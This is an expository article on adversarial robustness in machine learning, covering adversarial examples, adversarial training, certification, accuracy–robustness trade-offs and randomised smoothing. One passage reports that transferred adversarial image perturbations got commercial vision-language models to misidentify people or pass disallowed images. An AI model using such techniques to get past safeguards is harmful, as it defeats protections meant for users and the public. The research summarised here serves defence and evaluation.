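# Worst-case and typical-case robustness in machine learning

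## What a robustness guarantee promises

Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs change slightly. Researchers measure it in two main ways. Worst-case robustness requires the prediction to stay correct for every permitted change, including one that an opponent has searched for. Typical-case robustness requires it to stay correct with high probability when the inputs or the changes are drawn at random from a stated distribution. The same model can do very well on one measure and fail completely on the other. Many researchers look for useful guarantees between the two.

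The standard example is an image classifier. It receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour in each pixel, usually scaled from 0 to 1. It computes a score for each possible label ("panda", "gibbon", "ostrich") and outputs the label with the highest score. Its clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures it labels correctly.

### Adversarial examples

A network can be highly accurate on unaltered images and still mislabel images that have been changed very slightly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started with pictures that a network labelled correctly and ran an optimiser to find the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a different label of their choosing. They found such a change for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. With changes that a viewer could hardly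 see, they made AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, label a random selection of photographs as ostriches. They called the altered inputs adversarial examples.

Random changes do far less damage than deliberately chosen ones. Szegedy and colleagues tested a small network with two hidden layers on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. Chosen perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times as large, caused errors on only 5% of those images.

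A simple calculation accounts for much of the gap between worst-case and typical-case robustness. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a model that scores a picture by a weighted sum of its n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who can change each value by up to ε can shift the score by εmn by changing every value in the harmful direction. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is only about εm√n when the weights are of roughly equal size. The attacker's shift is therefore about 28 times the random one for a 784-pixel digit, and almost 390 times for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three values per pixel. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way, and attacks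 built on that assumption worked.

Adversarial perturbations still fool models newer than the networks that first showed the problem. Using a technique about a decade old, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, computed perturbations on freely available image models and submitted the altered images to commercial systems that answer questions about images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make the systems misidentify people or let through disallowed images, the attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the system and the task.

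### Perturbation sets and distances

A claim that a model withstands "small" changes must specify which changes count. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) first fix a perturbation set Δ, which contains the changes δ that the adversary may add to an input x, and then ask how the model behaves. This set is usually a ball, which contains every change whose size is at most a perturbation radius ε.

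The two most common measures of the size of a change are the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number, so an ℓ∞ radius caps the change to each pixel but lets the adversary change every pixel by the full amount at once. The ℓ2 distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so under an ℓ2 radius a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to others. For inputs with two numbers, the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ2 ball is a circle.

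A radius therefore means little unless the reader knows which distance it uses. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 permits a change of 0.5 to one of those numbers, or of about 0.009 to all of them. The common ℓ∞ radius for the same pictures is 8/255, which permits a change of about 0.031 to every number. Changing every number by that much gives an ℓ2 size of 1.74. The denominator is 255 because digital images store brightness in steps of 1/255. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the usual ℓ∞ radius is 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses this radius for both training and testing its main networks.

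These balls are a convenient but rough approximation of what looks the same to a person. Shifting a detailed photograph one pixel to the left can move it far outside the ball, though nobody would call it a different picture. Mądry and colleagues left better notions of similarity to future work.

### Three objectives for one loss

Training means choosing a model h that makes the loss ℓ(h(x), y) small. The loss is large when the model's answer h(x) on input x disagrees with the true label y. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) sets out three objectives that use the same loss and differ only in how they treat perturbations. E stands for an average.

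| Objective | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|
| Average over data | E over (x, y) of ℓ(h(x), y) |
| Average over data and random perturbations | E over (x, y) of [ E over δ of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ] |
| Average over data of the worst perturbation | E over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ] |

The worst-case loss over the allowed perturbations Δ is never smaller than the average loss under random perturbations from Δ, because a maximum is at least as large as an average. It is also never smaller than the loss on clean data, since Δ includes the option of changing nothing. The average loss under random perturbations can be higher or lower than the loss on clean data, and Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that random noise lowers the loss in many cases.

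Rice, Bair and colleagues summarise the criticisms of both ways of treating perturbations in *Robustness between the worst and average case*: the maximum loss gives too much weight to perturbations that would almost never occur by chance, while the average loss over random perturbations can miss small regions of high loss that still matter.

Adversarial training aims to minimise the worst-perturbation objective. For each training picture, the procedure first looks for a damaging perturbation using projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes how changing each pixel would affect the loss, takes a small step that raises the loss, moves the result back inside the ball if it has left, and repeats. The procedure then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way still labelled 46% of test pictures correctly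 under their strongest attacks.

Adding random noise during training takes much less computation than adversarial training, but it protects much less against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST, using an early, one-step version of adversarial training. Their ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples, and adversarial training cut that to 17.9%. Two networks trained on random noise of the same maximum size misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%.

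### Attacks and certificates

The weak point in adversarial training is that, for a deep network, nobody can find the maximum loss over the allowed perturbations exactly with a reasonable amount of computation. PGD instead returns the worst perturbation it finds. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same picture and kept arriving at nearly the same loss, which is somewhat reassuring. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better, but conceded that isolated, worse perturbations might exist.

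The loss that an attack finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so an attack can prove that a model is vulnerable but not that it is safe. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, showed how loose that bound can be. They re-tested several published defences with an attack that needs no gradients because it estimates its direction from trial perturbations. One ImageNet defence fell from 75% accuracy under its original test to 0% under the new attack, and a CIFAR-10 defence fell from 75% to below 10%. These defences had left the models' flaws in place and only made them hard for the earlier attacks to find. Adversarial training fared much better, with its accuracy staying close to the original 47%.

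A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius ε changes the prediction, and it yields an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to obtain one. It replaces each pixel value v with the interval from v − ε to v + ε and carries the intervals through the network layer by layer, which produces an interval of possible scores for each label. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is higher than the highest possible score of every other label, no perturbation within that radius can cause an error.

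The intervals widen at each layer and include combinations of scores that no actual picture produces. When a proof fails, the model may therefore be vulnerable, or the method may be too crude. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, call such a method incomplete. A complete method always determines whether the model is vulnerable, but the problem is NP-complete, and in practice complete methods become too slow for large networks. Li and colleagues also separate deterministic certificates from probabilistic ones, which rely on random sampling and may be wrong with a small stated probability, such as 0.1%.

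Applying an attack and a certificate to the same network gives an upper and a lower bound on its robust accuracy. The attack gives the upper bound and the certificate the lower. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The network, which was trained with certification in mind, has a clean accuracy of 79.21%. It withstands AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, on 68.39% of the images, and the verifier proves 65.08% safe. Its true worst-case accuracy at this radius is therefore between 65.08% and 68.39%.

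Melis and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, which looks better on clean accuracy (88.67%) and on accuracy under AutoAttack (72.41%). But the verifier could not prove any of the first ten pictures safe within 1,000 seconds, and they list the network's certified accuracy as roughly zero. This does not mean the network is fragile, because its worst-case accuracy is unknown and could be anywhere up to 72.41%.

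"Robust accuracy" can mean two things, so a number is of little use without the method behind it. Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single counterexample inside the certified radius refutes a certificate. A claim of 90% robust accuracy already allows for failures, so a single counterexample cannot refute it.

### A threshold on a line

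An example with a single number as input shows how far worst-case and typical-case robustness can diverge. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" when its input is 0 or more and "negative" otherwise. The input is x = 0.98, whose true label is positive, and the perturbation set is all shifts between −1 and 1, so ε = 1.

The classifier is wrong only when the shift is below −0.98. A uniformly random shift falls in that range with probability 0.02/2, or 1%. The worst shift, −1, moves the input to −0.02, where the classifier is wrong. With a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the three objectives at this point are 0 for the clean input, 0.01 for the average over random shifts, and 1 for the maximum.

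Testing the point with ten random shifts will find no error about nine times in ten, but pushing the input towards the threshold finds the error at once. A certificate exists for every radius up to 0.98 and for none beyond. Increasing the radius from 0.98 to 1 raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 1, but raises the random failure rate only from 0 to 1%.

### Four questions

A complete robustness guarantee specifies who picks the input, what changes the adversary may make, the probability that the guarantee holds, and whether the model may abstain (answer "don't know" instead of giving a label).

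In the worst-case objective above, the adversary chooses the perturbation, but the picture is drawn at random. The objective is therefore an average over pictures, which hides the weakest ones, and an attacker who can also choose the picture will choose one that is weaker than average. Jung and Szyller gave wrong labels to 1% of the training pictures, choosing ones close to a decision boundary, and trained a network adversarially on the result. At a radius of 8/255, an attack could restore the original label on 91.1% of the pictures whose wrong label the network had learned, compared with a success rate of 36.82% on ordinary pictures. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because some of the gap presumably comes from the false labels themselves, which contradict what the network learned from similar pictures.

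A probabilistic guarantee depends on the source of randomness. In the threshold example, the classifier fails 1% of the time when the shift is uniformly distributed. If a coin flip chose between shifts of −1 and 1, the same classifier would fail half the time. Randomness can also enter after the adversary chooses a shift. Suppose the adversary shifts the input to −0.02, and uniform noise then moves it by up to 0.1 in either direction. The probability of error drops from 100% to 60%. Smoothed analysis, the study of adversarial choices perturbed by noise, builds on this effect.

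A classifier can also avoid errors under attack by abstaining. If the threshold classifier answers "don't know" whenever its input lies within 0.05 of zero, the worst shift from 0.98 produces an abstention instead of an error. But the classifier also abstains on ordinary inputs in that band, so a guarantee of this kind has to come with an abstention rate, the share of unattacked inputs that get no answer.

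The adversaries and guarantees in the table correspond to different answers to the four questions. A smoothed adversary, in the table's sense, chooses a distribution, and the input is then drawn at random from it. The smoothness s limits how tightly that distribution can concentrate around any one point. Probabilistic robustness requires correct answers on all but a small share ρ of perturbations.

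| Guarantee or adversary | Who picks the input? | Which changes? | With what probability? | Abstention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case robustness | Chance | Any within ε | Holds for every change | No |
| Smoothed analysis | An adversary, then noise blurs the choice | Any choice, plus the noise | On average over the noise | No |
| Certificate from random noise | Chance | Any within the certified radius | Every change, at a stated confidence | Yes, when the evidence is too thin |
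| Smoothed adversary | Chance, from a distribution that the adversary picks | Density at most 1/s times that of a base distribution | On average over the draws | No |
| Adversary limited to random directions | Chance | Any distance, along random directions only | High, over the choice of directions | Yes |
| Adversary who inserts inputs | Chance for the stream, the adversary for the insertions | Extra inputs; the rest stay as they are | On average over the stream | Yes |
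| Probabilistic robustness | Chance | Random ones from a stated distribution | All but a share ρ of changes | No |
| Radius set from data | Chance | Any within a radius that depends on the data | Holds for every change | Depends on the method |

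## What worst-case guarantees cost in accuracy and data

Critics call worst-case robustness too pessimistic because it can lower accuracy on every input but helps only on inputs that somebody attacks. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, give the example of a self-driving car, which will pass many ordinary street signs and hardly any doctored ones. If a robust model reads the ordinary signs less accurately, the car's designer might reasonably prefer a standard model. The strength of this argument depends on how much accuracy is lost, which researchers have measured, and on whether better training could prevent the loss, which they dispute.

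### Accuracy on public benchmarks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image models built to resist adversarial attacks, lists each model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack. If someone finds a more damaging attack, the leaderboard also lists the lower accuracy. Most entries have no certificate, so their robust accuracies are only upper bounds on worst-case accuracy.

In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The model from Mądry and colleagues' original work on adversarial training had a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the same test. An add-on called MeanSparse seemed to raise the robust accuracy record to 75.28%, but a stronger attack lowered that figure to 73.10%.

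The fairest comparison is between networks of the same size. The leaderboard includes a standard version of WideResNet-28-10, a common image network, with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. The best robustly trained versions reach about 92% and 67%. One of them is 2.34 points lower than the standard version in clean accuracy and 67.31 points higher in robust accuracy. If all errors are equally bad, it gives more correct answers than the standard network once more than about 3.4% of inputs are attacked. This comparison slightly favors the robust network, which, unlike the standard one, was trained on 20 million additional synthetic images.

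Most robust models lose more than this. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) matched 184 of the 186 models on RobustBench with standard models of the same architecture or, for about half of them, a related one. The average loss of clean accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. For the milder ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it was 3.5 points. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss shrinks to 14.0 points and the others change little. These averages also include many old models. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, the latest year on the leaderboard.

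On ImageNet, the largest network in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), XCiT-L12, reached 82.65% clean accuracy with standard training. The robust version of the same network scored 75.8% on a sample of 1,000 pictures in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. The gap of about seven points is approximate because the two figures come from different test pictures, and the 2022 paper put the loss for this kind of network at about 10%. If the standard network fails on every attacked picture, the robust one is more accurate overall only when more than about 12% of inputs are attacked.

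| Test and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, standard | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, robust | 92.44% | 67.31% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, robust | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small network trained for certification | 44.73% | 32.64% (32.24% proved) | RobustBench |
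| ImageNet, 4/255 | XCiT-L12, robust | 75.8% | 49.6% | *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse, robust | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |

The small certified network dates from 2020, but it gives an idea of how much more accuracy a network can lose when its robustness must be proved than when it must only resist known attacks. The Swin-L figure may be somewhat too high, since stronger attacks lowered both MeanSparse results near the top of the CIFAR-10 list.

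### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no training method can achieve robustness without losing accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and n weak features. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

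With p = 0.95, n = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label's 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses the average is therefore more accurate than one that uses the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

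An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature by that amount towards the wrong label. The weak features then look exactly as they would under the opposite label, so their average points to the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature has size 1, so a shift of 0.06 hardly changes it. If a coin toss instead decides whether each weak feature moves up or down by 0.06, their average typically moves by only 0.0006. The severe worst-case conflict between accuracy and robustness therefore practically disappears in the typical case.

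Tsipras and colleagues proved that if ε is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean error rate of at most δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). This is because the classifier cannot tell whether the strong feature is wrong or an attacker has flipped the weak ones. Suppose the strong feature points to −1 and the weak ones to +1. Without an attacker, this means the strong feature is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p. With an attacker, it usually means the strong feature is right and the attacker has flipped the weak ones, which happens with probability p.

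A classifier that sides with the strong feature in a share s of such conflicts has a clean error rate of at least (1 − p)s, so s can be at most δ/(1 − p). Under attack, siding with the strong feature gives the right answer with probability ps, which is at most δp/(1 − p). The classifier could also be right under attack by contradicting both kinds of feature when they agree, but that loses more clean accuracy for each correct answer it gains, so it cannot raise the limit.

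For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. At 99% clean accuracy, δ = 0.01, so robust accuracy is at most 19%. The limit is 76% at 96% clean accuracy and 95% at 95% clean accuracy, which a classifier reaches by using the strong feature alone. In this range, each extra point of clean accuracy lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points.

More data cannot help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution. On real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when the training set was small, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when the set was large. That would fit the toy model, since learning to use weak features takes a lot of data.

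### How far apart are real classes?

Yang and colleagues replied that real images do not resemble this task. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each picture to the nearest picture of a different class in four datasets, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy pictures. The datasets included SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains a subset of the ImageNet classes.

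| Dataset | Closest pair within training set | Closest test–training pair | Twice the usual radius (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

The balls of radius ε around two pictures meet only if the pictures are at most 2ε apart. In all four datasets, the closest pair is more than 2ε apart.

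They then proved that separation makes perfect robustness possible. Suppose any two possible pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier picks the class with the nearest member. An unaltered picture is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. An attacker who moves it by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the rest, so the prediction stays correct. The classifier's clean and robust accuracy are both 100%. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off in image classification comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

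The two theorems are about different distributions, so they do not contradict each other. In the toy task the classes overlap, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features follow normal distributions, which are unbounded. The attacker's radius is also at least as large as the gap of 2η between the class means for each weak feature.

The distance measurements, however, are weaker evidence than they look, because data from the toy task would pass the separation test by a wider margin than any of the four image sets, even though the trade-off is provable for that task. In a sample of 50,000 toy inputs with 10,000 weak features each, the closest pair from opposite classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart in ℓ∞ distance, over 30 times the required 2ε of 0.12. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any single feature, and among 10,000 noisy features at least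 one difference is nearly always large.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the full distributions. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since the test sets contained none. In the toy task, though, a classifier faces an unavoidable trade-off even when the sample has no close pairs. This is possible because in high dimensions it is easy to separate the inputs at hand but hard to find a rule that also works on new ones.

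In their training experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of its training pictures correctly, and about 93% under PGD attack. On test pictures, these figures fell to 83.51% and 43.51%. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap. On SVHN, it raised one robust method's clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Standard training with dropout reached 96.66% clean accuracy, so dropout recovered only some of the clean accuracy lost to robust training.

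### Smoothness and overlapping classes

*A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (Bahmani, 2025) proves a general bound that accounts for both results. For any classifier, the clean error rate plus the robust error rate is at least the share of inputs that lie within ε of a decision boundary. A perturbation within ε can change the prediction for such an input. The old and new predictions cannot both be correct, so the input counts toward at least one of the two error rates.

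Accuracy therefore conflicts with robustness when no near-optimal predictor is smooth, meaning that every very accurate classifier has boundaries close to many inputs. If every classifier with at most 1% clean error has a boundary within ε of 30% of inputs, each has a robust error of at least 29%. In the toy task with p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must have a boundary within ε of at least 80% of inputs. On Yang and colleagues' separated data, the nearest-class rule is perfectly accurate and keeps its boundaries away from the inputs, so the bound implies no conflict. Bahmani's result leaves open which case real photographs resemble. To settle that, the two sides need to show whether any very accurate classifier keeps its boundaries away from most photographs.

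Bahmani also shows that in linear regression with n uncorrelated inputs and a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, the largest ℓ∞ radius a predictor can withstand without a large loss of accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The toy task has the same scaling, since η = 0.03 is 3/√10,000.

Overlap between classes always limits robust accuracy, but it need not create a trade-off with clean accuracy. Suppose the input is a single number, and the two classes follow bell curves with means −1 and 1 and variance 1. The threshold 0 gives both the best clean accuracy (84%) and the best robust accuracy for ε = 0.5 (69%), so robustness requires no loss of clean accuracy. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, studied such one-dimensional problems and found that the best robust boundary is often within ε of the best standard one. Sometimes several classifiers tie for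 the best robust accuracy but differ in clean accuracy, so choosing the one with the highest clean accuracy reduces the loss.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, tried to calculate the limit that overlap between classes sets on certified accuracy for real datasets. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, given that some inputs could belong to more than one class. Robustness requires each picture's label to hold throughout the ball around it. Zhang and Sun model this by blurring each class's distribution over the ball, and prove that blurring never reduces the Bayes error. In one synthetic dataset, the Bayes error rose from 5.39% to 9.66%. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, they put the limit on certified accuracy at 67.49%, when the best published result was 62.84%.

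The 67.49% limit at 2/255 is probably too low. Zhang and Sun estimate each class's distribution by placing a smooth bump around every sample picture. With 3,072 numbers per picture, the bumps can easily create overlap between classes that does not exist in the data. They cite a Bayes error of 3.1% to 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing pictures, but the best standard CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has an error rate of 0.5%. The top model on RobustBench also withstands known attacks on 73.71% of pictures at 8/255, a radius four times as large. Either those attacks miss failures on at least 6% of the pictures, or the true limit at 2/255 is above 67.49%.

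Zhang and Sun have a point against Yang and colleagues, because photographs lose information and human annotators gave no single fixed label to over a third of the CIFAR-10 pictures. This is good evidence that the classes overlap somewhat, but not that they overlap enough to rule out robustness on a third of pictures.

### The cost in data

Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, finding it may take far more data than finding one that is only accurate. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and the sign of one particular input feature always gives the label. A learner can reach 100% clean accuracy using that feature alone, but it needs more data to become robust.

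In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) calculated how much more data robustness requires in a simple case. Two classes form bell-shaped clouds around opposite points in n dimensions, and the noise in each feature may be much larger than the signal. One labelled example can be enough for 99% clean accuracy, but for robustness at a fixed ℓ∞ radius, every learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly as √n.

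With one training example, the obvious classifier uses that example's values as its weights, and these are mostly noise. On a clean input, the errors in the weights largely cancel, but an attacker can make them add up by pushing each feature against the sign of its weight. Averaging over about √n examples reduces the noise enough to make the attack fail.

Results on RobustBench suggest that data also matters a lot in practice. One 2024 method reached 85.31% clean and 57.09% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra data. With 20 million synthetic images and a slightly shallower network, it reached 92.16% and 67.73%. The top model used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set.

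A learner may also have to look beyond the classifiers it would normally consider. In ordinary learning, it can pick any classifier in a given class that fits its examples. The number of examples it needs is roughly proportional to the class's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved that for one class with a VC dimension of only 1, picking a classifier from the class fails under worst-case perturbations, however many examples the learner has.

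The construction has 3m inputs whose balls do not overlap, and the correct label is always "positive". Each classifier in the class answers "positive" everywhere except at one point inside each of m balls, and no two classifiers share any of these points. The data come from only 2m of the inputs. At least one classifier has all its exceptions in the other m balls, so it is perfectly robust on the data.

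After seeing m different examples, the learner still has 2m unseen inputs and cannot tell which half of them matter. If it picks a classifier whose m exceptions lie in the balls around these unseen inputs, about half the exceptions will be in balls that matter, and the classifier will fail on about a quarter of the data. The rule "always answer positive" would be perfectly robust, but it is not in the class. Because m can be any size, Montasser and colleagues could combine such classes into one on which every learner fails if it must choose a classifier from that class.

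They also proved that when d is finite, a learner can always succeed if it may use predictors outside the class, such as a vote among several classifiers. But the number of examples their proof requires can grow exponentially with d.

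## Smoothed analysis and certificates from random noise

Computer scientists encountered the gap between worst-case and typical-case guarantees long before the first attacks on image classifiers. Some algorithms have been fast on every problem people used them for, but mathematicians can construct problems on which they would take far too long to finish. Smoothed analysis explains this difference by letting an adversary choose the problem and then adding random noise to it.

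### Why the simplex method runs fast

Solving a linear program means finding the values of k variables that maximise a weighted sum while satisfying m linear constraints, such as limits on fuel, staff or time. The points that satisfy all the constraints form a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides, and the best point is normally one of its corners. The simplex method, which the mathematician George Dantzig invented in the 1940s, moves along the edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. "It has always run fast, and nobody's seen it not be fast," the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts says in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025).

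In practice, the number of steps the simplex method takes grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. But *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) recounts that, for almost every major rule for choosing the next corner, researchers have found linear programs that force exponentially many steps. In November 2026, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a polyhedron, so no simplex method that only follows edges can be polynomial in the worst case. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts sees little practical relevance in this, since the smallest polyhedron in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions.

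The bad news concerns the simplex method, not linear programming itself, which has long had other algorithms that run in polynomial time. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) reports a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming from that same month, meaning one whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have.

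In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers tried to explain the simplex method's speed by studying random linear programs, on which it needs few steps on average. But real programs have recognisable structure that random ones lack, so it is unclear how much these averages explain.

### The worst input after noise

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001. Their adversary may write down any linear program, scaled so that the numbers in each constraint form a vector of length at most 1. Nature then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every one of those numbers. If T is the number of steps and z is a vector of standard normal noise, the smoothed cost is

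max over inputs x of [ E over z of T(x + σz) ].

The adversary can know the algorithm and the noise level, but has to choose x before nature draws the noise.

Suppose a classifier takes a single number as input and fails only on an interval 0.001 wide. An adversary who aims at the centre of that interval always succeeds without noise, and almost always at σ = 0.0001, but only 38% of the time at σ = 0.001, 4% at σ = 0.01 and 0.4% at σ = 0.1. If the interval were ten units wide, none of these noise levels would stop the attack. Smoothed analysis therefore gives little weight to failures that depend on very exact inputs, but still counts those that fill a large region.

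For linear programs, a σ close to zero gives the worst case. Once σ exceeds about 1/√k, each constraint contains more noise than structure, and the measure approaches the average over random programs. Most research concerns small σ, because small noise preserves the large-scale structure of the adversary's problem.

In 2001, Spielman and Teng proved that one version of the simplex method needs at most on the order of σ⁻³⁰k⁵⁵m⁸⁶ steps, which is polynomial but far too large to predict a running time. For 10 variables and 20 constraints, k⁵⁵m⁸⁶ is about 10^167, while a polyhedron of that size has at most 184,756 corners. Bach and Huiberts reduced the part of the bound that depends on the noise to σ^(−1/2) k^(11/4) (log m)^(7/4), the best so far. Halving σ multiplies this bound by at most 1.41, compared with about a billion for Spielman and Teng's. Bach and Huiberts also constructed linear programs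 on which, even after the noise is added, every route between some pair of corners takes on the order of σ^(−1/2) steps, up to logarithmic factors, so no simplex method that follows edges can do much better as σ shrinks.

These proofs use a version of the method that starts at the best corner for an easier goal, gradually turns that goal into the real one, and moves whenever a different corner becomes the best. The two goals determine a plane, and the corners the method visits lie on the outline of the polyhedron's shadow on that plane. An adversary can give the shadow exponentially many corners, but only by packing them very closely together, and noise in the constraints tends to destroy such fine detail. Bach and Huiberts obtained their better bound by picking the starting goal at random, so that the adversary cannot prepare the polyhedron for a particular plane.

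The same argument could protect a classifier if noise enters after the attacker acts. For example, someone who puts a sticker on a street sign cannot control the light, the angle or the camera's sensor. The argument does not cover someone who uploads an image file, because they control every pixel and no noise follows. Researchers have also extended the idea to learners who repeatedly face an adversary whose choices are perturbed by noise.

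### When the defender adds the noise

The defender can add the missing noise. Linear-programming software already does something similar by slightly perturbing the constraint limits, and Huiberts cites earlier work showing that simplex methods with such perturbations run in polynomial time.

For classifiers, the technique is called randomised smoothing. It turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, where g(x) is the label that f gives most often to copies of x with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Earlier researchers had proved that g is robust within some ℓ2 radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that such a proof can give.

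In both smoothed analysis and randomised smoothing, the noise is added after the attacker acts. Smoothed analysis measures an average over single draws of the noise, whereas g returns the label that f gives most often over all draws. Suppose f labels 63% of the noisy copies of an attacked picture correctly. A system that applies f to one noisy copy is wrong 37% of the time, but g is always right on that picture, which is how random noise can produce a worst-case guarantee.

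Nobody can compute the vote exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their certification procedure, with the settings they normally used, has four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. Compute from this count a number p that, with 99.9% confidence, is no higher than the candidate's true share.
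4. If p is above 1/2, return the candidate label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The normal distribution function Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The 0.1% error allowance applies to each input separately, so an average of up to ten certificates might be invalid among 10,000 certified pictures.

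Users who only need a label need far fewer copies. The system counts the votes for the two most frequent labels and abstains unless the lead would be very unlikely if both labels were equally probable. With 100 copies and a 0.1% error allowance, it needs a vote of at least 67 to 33 to give an answer. At σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

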